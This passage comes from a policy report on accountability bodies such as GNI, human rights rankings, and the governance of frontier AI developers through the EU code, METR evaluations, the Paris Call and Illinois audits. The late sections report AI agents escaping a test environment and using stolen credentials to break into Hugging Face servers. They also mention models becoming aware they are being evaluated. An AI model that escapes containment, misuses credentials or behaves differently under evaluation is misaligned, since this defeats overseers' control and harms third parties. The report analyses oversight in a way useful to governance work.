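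MSI Integrity, which had also profiled GNI, reached a harsher conclusion in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). The report reviewed 40 international multistakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies, drawing on about ten years of research into their rules and governance. It found the initiatives useful for learning and building trust, but not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people whose rights were at risk or giving them a remedy. Because the report examined how the initiatives worked and had no comparison group of companies, it provides strong evidence of flaws in their design but much weaker evidence about what companies would have done without them.

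RDR's staff take a more favourable view of GNI in particular. In *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, Ndiwalana argues that telecoms companies have used GNI to share information with rights groups that they considered too risky to publish, and that their departure from GNI leaves users less protected. A ranking based on public documents would miss that benefit. MSI Integrity and Ndiwalana could both be right, because a confidential warning to a rights group can be valuable even if the body that arranged it cannot punish a company.

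### Better policies without better conduct

Even if GNI had caused all of the joiners' gains, those gains would be in published policies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's Corporate Human Rights Benchmark indicates how far policies can move ahead of practice. It covers 244 large companies in food, clothing, extraction, electronics manufacturing and car making. Its analysis excludes the 2017 results because the method had changed so much, and compares each company's first and latest assessments using only the 96 elements that remained highly comparable. RDR's long-run scores would be more useful if they were analyzed the same way.

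| What the benchmark measures | Requirements met in the latest assessment | Gain since the first, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | 6 |
| Human rights in management systems | 30% | 7 |
| Complaints and remedies | 28% | 6 |
| Human rights due diligence | About 25% | 4 |
| Board accountability | 21% | 7 |
| Practices that prevent harm | 15% | 4 |

Altogether, 64% of the companies improved, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024). They did worst on practices, with only 12% buying from suppliers in a way that respected human rights, one percentage point more than at the start. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Need to Move From Process to Impact* (2024), almost half of the companies identified human rights risks, but only 16% acted on what they found.

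In the benchmark, improvements in management systems, such as training and clear responsibility for human rights, accounted for 47% of the variation in improvements elsewhere, including due diligence and remedies. So the procedures that GNI's assessors recommend, such as training and senior committees, may well lead to more substantial changes later. However, researchers scored all of these areas from companies' public disclosures, so a company that hired a good human rights team might do better in every category partly because the team wrote better reports.

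Companies that investors had pressed on human rights improved 15% faster than the rest. That suggests outside pressure can work, although investors may have chosen companies that were likely to respond.

A company's score can change without any known change in its conduct. AT&T's score fell more than any other telecoms company's in 2026, mainly because the company revised its human rights web page and removed details about oversight and risk assessments. AT&T may have cut the work itself or only the description of it, and its score would be the same in either case.

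Rankings can also overstate a company's performance, which matters more to users than understating it. MTN came second in 2026, but its figures leave out government surveillance demands at Irancell, its 49%-owned Iranian operator. MTN says that its minority stake does not let it influence management. Its first transparency report had included Iran, which accounted for by far the most demands for user data, but MTN replaced it with a version without those figures. Irancell's users can therefore learn almost nothing from MTN's score, although it is informative for customers in South Africa.

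Telenor is the most serious case, because it had a good-faith finding from GNI and good governance scores, and the public now knows more about what happened in Myanmar. In 2026 RDR still ranked it third for governance and gave it the highest network management score of the 12 companies. Yet in 2024 Norway's contact point for responsible business found that Telenor had breached international standards on due diligence in Myanmar, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Telenor ASA*. Ndiwalana reports that in 2026, in response to legal action, Telenor admitted giving the military government call logs and location data of suspected political opponents after the 2021 coup. Activists say this led to arrests and executions.

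Telenor's staff in Myanmar may have had no safe way to refuse. But neither GNI's assessment nor RDR's index, which examined Telenor's services in Norway, disclosed the handovers. They became public through a complaint by civil society groups and a legal system that could make the company answer.

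## What the record implies for bodies governing frontier AI

Outsiders who want to check the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) face the same difficulty as those who rated Telenor. A few now see much of what happens inside these companies, but mostly because the companies have agreed to give them access.

### An industry forum and a European code

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has no seats for outsiders. According to its *Membership* page, a member must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out rights groups. In *Our mission*, the Forum also promises to work with others in the field, but it does not seem to give them a vote or an advisory seat. Non-profits hold about half the board of the Partnership on AI, which has published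 guidance on deploying large models, but nobody checks whether companies follow the guidance.

Civil society had a larger role in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts chosen by the European Commission began drafting the code in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants. But the Act gives companies and civil society different roles. The article quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* lets the EU's AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

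The European Commission let everyone comment on the EU AI Code of Practice in meetings or in writing, and gave model providers extra workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies were in those workshops, according to Euronews. Other participants could do little in their own workshops except upvote questions with emojis. In June 2025, with the text nearly finished, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) criticized the Commission for giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

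Google, by contrast, complained to the European Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The European Partnership for Democracy put civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. Google may have been right that developers were outnumbered, since few companies build such models. But private workshops with the drafters probably gave developers more influence than making up a large share of a thousand-person consultation would have.

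In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), participants protested that the third draft of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice had moved several risks into a voluntary appendix, including risks to fundamental rights and the spread of child sexual abuse material. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said the final code, published that July, contained important provisions on fundamental rights but that model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* also praised the final text but criticised the closed-door meetings with industry. The protest may have helped improve the final text, but lawmakers, who had more power than the groups that signed the letter, were also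 pressing the Commission not to weaken the Act.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the code would be useful for governing AI far beyond Europe. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but the AI Act still binds them.

### Evaluators, the Paris Call and the Illinois audits

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It does not sit on a partnership's board, so its role is closer to that of GNI's assessors than to a civil society member's. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry, much like GNI's cycle.

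Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report (2026). A METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had considerably closer contact with the companies than GNI's assessors, who read documents and interview staff.

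Governments and companies promised more outside evaluation in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed that day, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four civil society organisations, including LawZero, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies but no civil society signers.

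The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets METR evaluate its models on terms the company sets could therefore keep this second promise without changing anything. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

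Illinois went further. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the first law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York have similar laws without the audit requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The audit details below come from the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly.

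| | GNI assessment | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Member companies, every two to three years | Four companies, by choice | Every large developer, every year |
| Who pays | The company | Donors, though companies supply free access to their models | The company, which may not tie payment to the result |
| What the outsider sees | Documents and staff, except what the company may withhold | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, perhaps only on site |
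| What the outsider judges | Good-faith effort to apply GNI's principles | The risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the company | Whether the company substantially complied with the law |
| Who controls publication | GNI publishes a summary that the company has vetted | METR writes the report, but companies decide which non-public evidence it may include | The company publishes a redacted report within 30 days and must explain the redactions |

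The Illinois audit has two advantages over GNI's assessment. Companies cannot opt out, and the public gets the auditor's report, not just a summary. But it may share the weakness of a procedural test. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the law lists ten subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer decide how strict to be. A company could pass by carefully following a modest framework. State officials also receive only a redacted copy of the report.

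### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Less than three weeks later, the company dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

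OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not connect the dismissals with METR. It also denied abandoning its commitment to safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

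Each of the three gave a different reason for being dismissed:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
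- Balesni believed OpenAI had put its short-term corporate interests ahead of safety. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring.

In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

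Only Korbak's case directly concerns METR, and the evidence for that is his own report of a conversation. OpenAI has published nothing specific enough for outsiders to test. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so Korbak may have broken a rule that OpenAI thought was clear while following what he took to be normal practice.

The dispute shows that even generous access depends on employees whom the company can dismiss. If staff become afraid to answer an evaluator's questions, a promise of access is much less useful. EFF had a similar problem at GNI in 2013, when secret orders stopped company staff from speaking frankly. The dispute does not show that METR lost any access. METR had already published its report, and the researchers warned of a cutback without saying that one had happened.

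Whistleblower law would not fully solve this. The Illinois law protects employees who take certain concerns to state or federal officials, to their managers or to colleagues with authority to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also help OpenAI, because it could point to the rule someone had broken.

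### Votes and published reasons

The record of earlier partnerships only weakly supports giving outsiders votes. GNI's non-company directors vote on company conduct, yet its board appears never to have made a negative finding. Their votes also did not prevent the board from removing "compliance" from GNI's documents, according to the NYU center. EFF had a vote at W3C and lost, partly because it could not choose the question being voted on. GIFCT's advisers had no votes and did no better when they wanted something the companies did not.

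Votes might be more useful early, on matters such as who evaluates a model and which risks they look at. GNI's experience offers some support for this, because its non-company members suggested most of the cases that assessors studied in 2021/22. However, a group that has voted to approve an evaluation shares responsibility for it, and may then find it harder to criticise the company for releasing the model.

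The evidence better supports a duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice, which is also less burdensome. Most of what outsiders know about GIFCT's response to advice comes from documents that GIFCT and its advisers published. GNI's companies must account for the recommendations they reject, and the returning companies had acted on earlier ones. In October 2025, METR similarly published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up.

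None of these cases proves that a company accepted advice because it would have had to explain a refusal. Advisers may also start asking for what they expect to get, to make their record look better. GIFCT's committee became less demanding after it cut its list to three priorities, although it had other reasons for doing so. Companies could keep sensitive reasons in a confidential annex, as long as they made the rejection public.

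### Access and the right to publish

The case for guaranteed access is the strongest, though it rests mainly on failures. Advisers to the Deepfake Detection Challenge arrived too late to influence the data, GNI's assessors could easily have missed Dragonfly, and GIFCT's database has stayed closed to researchers. These cases show what goes wrong without access, but not that a guarantee would fix these problems, because none of the three partnerships has offered one.

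A useful guarantee of access would specify how long before a release the evaluator gets the model, which internal records the evaluator may read, and who replaces a contact who leaves or is dismissed. It would also bar the company from ending access partway through an evaluation. The main drawback is weaker security, since each person with access is another possible source of a leak. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to see its problems as the staff do.

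The evidence for giving civil society members a right to publish is fairly good. The Fair Labor Association has published violations at individual factories and is still operating. Telenor's handovers became public only through a complaint and legal action. Still, publication alone has rarely led to a traceable change in company conduct.

METR's arrangement lets companies keep confidential facts out of its report, but they cannot edit the report or its conclusions. This seems a sensible model for other bodies, particularly if evaluators could also say how much a company had withheld and whether that affected the conclusions.

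Publication can make companies less open. Telecoms companies told rights groups at GNI things that they would not have published. A developer that expects everything it says to be made public will tell its evaluators less and may write less down. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards.

### Funding and a baseline

No company is on record as having withdrawn money to change a partnership's finding. The evidence that funding matters is more indirect. For example, the MIT Media Lab decided to stay in the Partnership on AI while its director was, by Ochigame's account, seeking money from technology executives. Too little money is also a problem, as the NYU center complained about GNI.

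METR is funded by donations, so the companies it assesses do not pay it directly. But they give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge for model use. Without these, a large evaluation could be very expensive. Relying on donors could also let a few of them shape which risks evaluators study.

Illinois law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses its auditor and could choose another the next year. The same law charges large developers a proportionate share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could fund the audits through a similar charge and let the state assign the auditors. That would remove an incentive for auditors to please developers, though a state agency with few AI specialists might choose badly.

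The evidence strongly supports recording a baseline, meaning what a company was doing before it joined, but only as a way of measuring influence. The telecoms companies that joined GNI already scored about twice as high as the others in the 2017 ranking, and nobody had scored them on the same basis before they became observers. Adobe and Microsoft were working on signed image data years before the Partnership on AI recommended such methods. Without a baseline, a partnership can easily take credit for things its members were already doing.

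For a frontier developer, the baseline could be short. It might record whether outsiders test models before release, how many days they get, whether they may publish, and how often the company acts on their findings. Recording this would cost little compared with developing a model. A company could delay an improvement until after the baseline to look better later. The field also moves fast, so the record would need updating at least once a year. For companies that have already made commitments, researchers could use the safety frameworks that California's law requires large developers to publish.

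### Leaving in public

There is little evidence that public exits influence companies, since no company visibly changed course after one. The refusal to join GIFCT's advisory committee may have been more effective, by prompting a human rights assessment. In that case, eighteen groups acted together before lending GIFCT their names.

Exit letters have been much more useful as information. The NYU center's letter, for example, is the only source for why GNI dropped the word "compliance". A body could easily protect this source by exempting a departing member's reasons from its confidentiality rules and by publishing a list of all members who leave or are removed for inactivity. A joining group could also state what would make it leave. No group in the three partnerships seems to have done this, so its effect is untested.

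Civil society groups have more to lose by leaving a partnership in frontier AI. METR has named only five companies as partners in its risk assessments, so if it left one, it would lose its view of a large part of the industry. A company would know this when deciding how seriously to take a threat to leave.

### The case against stricter terms

Companies may refuse to join an agreement, or leave it. X gave up its GIFCT membership in 2025, Telefónica and Vodafone left GNI, and Meta refused to sign the EU code. This is an argument for a loose agreement that includes every developer over a strict one that includes half of them. GNI made this choice in 2015 when it promised membership to the telecoms companies.

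The argument is reasonable, but companies may not join even when the terms are soft. The Paris Call asked developers for little beyond what they were already doing, but Google and Meta did not sign on the day. Strict terms have also worked where companies wanted something in return. Applicants to GIFCT published human rights commitments and transparency reports because they could not join without them. Companies also cannot opt out of a law as they can leave a voluntary body. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will want to operate in those states. This may be a reason to put the strictest requirements into law and use voluntary bodies for information that companies would share only in confidence.

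Some security information must stay secret. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, would let a thief run the model without its developer's safeguards. The Illinois law therefore lets developers stop auditors from copying documents, taking notes or removing anything from the premises. GNI's reviewers already work under similar rules. But the company is the first to decide what counts as secret. The Illinois attorney general could perhaps challenge an excessive redaction in court, but would have to suspect it from the redacted copy.

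There is also a shortage of organisations that can test a frontier model. The Illinois law requires auditors to have experience of using experts in frontier AI safety and bars anyone with a financial interest in the developer, which may leave very few eligible auditors. GIFCT's committee found that many of its civil society members had too little time to take part fully, even though its subject was less technical.

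But a group can make a useful contribution without being able to test a model. WITNESS brought the concerns of at-risk communities to the Partnership on AI's framework. The protest about the EU code concerned which risks should count, and a children's charity is as entitled to an opinion on that as an engineer. Rights groups could help choose what evaluators test and question them about the results, as GNI's reviewers do. They would then depend on the evaluators' account of the tests, much as EFF once depended on the companies' accounts.

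### How frontier AI differs from censorship and terrorist content

The comparison of telecoms companies inside and outside GNI depended on three that joined, and a similar comparison of frontier developers would be weaker still because there are so few of them. Researchers will have to work from individual cases, which makes dated requests and published replies more important. But the small number also means evaluators could realistically examine every leading developer each year, which GNI has never done with its members.

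Many of the harms that bodies governing frontier AI would try to prevent have not happened yet. In contrast, GNI began after a court had jailed a journalist, and GIFCT changed its structure after the murders in Christchurch. The Illinois law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Groups acting for people in Myanmar could file a complaint against Telenor, but a catastrophe that has not occurred has no victims who could complain. If a safeguard prevents a catastrophe, there may be no evidence that it worked.

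Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can partly fill the gap. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the reports will be exempt from freedom of information requests. The state will publish only anonymised, combined figures, starting in 2029, so rights groups will know less about these incidents than they would about a factory fire.

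Evaluators of frontier AI such as METR can run the same model many times under different conditions, whereas GNI's assessors cannot make a government repeat a censorship order to see how a company responds. Such tests give better evidence than a company's description of its procedures, provided they resemble real use. That may be getting harder to ensure. According to the letter from the dismissed researchers, Balesni was one of the first people to notice AI models becoming aware that someone was evaluating them.

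GNI's companies and rights groups also had a common opponent, since both disliked many of the government demands they discussed. Outside evaluators of AI examine what the company itself has chosen to build, so they and the company have less reason to agree, and the evaluators have more reason to want government support.

The danger can also arise before a company has released anything. Ranking Digital Rights could score telecoms companies from their published policies, but studying OpenAI's public products would not have revealed the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the escape began in a test environment. Illinois will require large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but those summaries will also be confidential.
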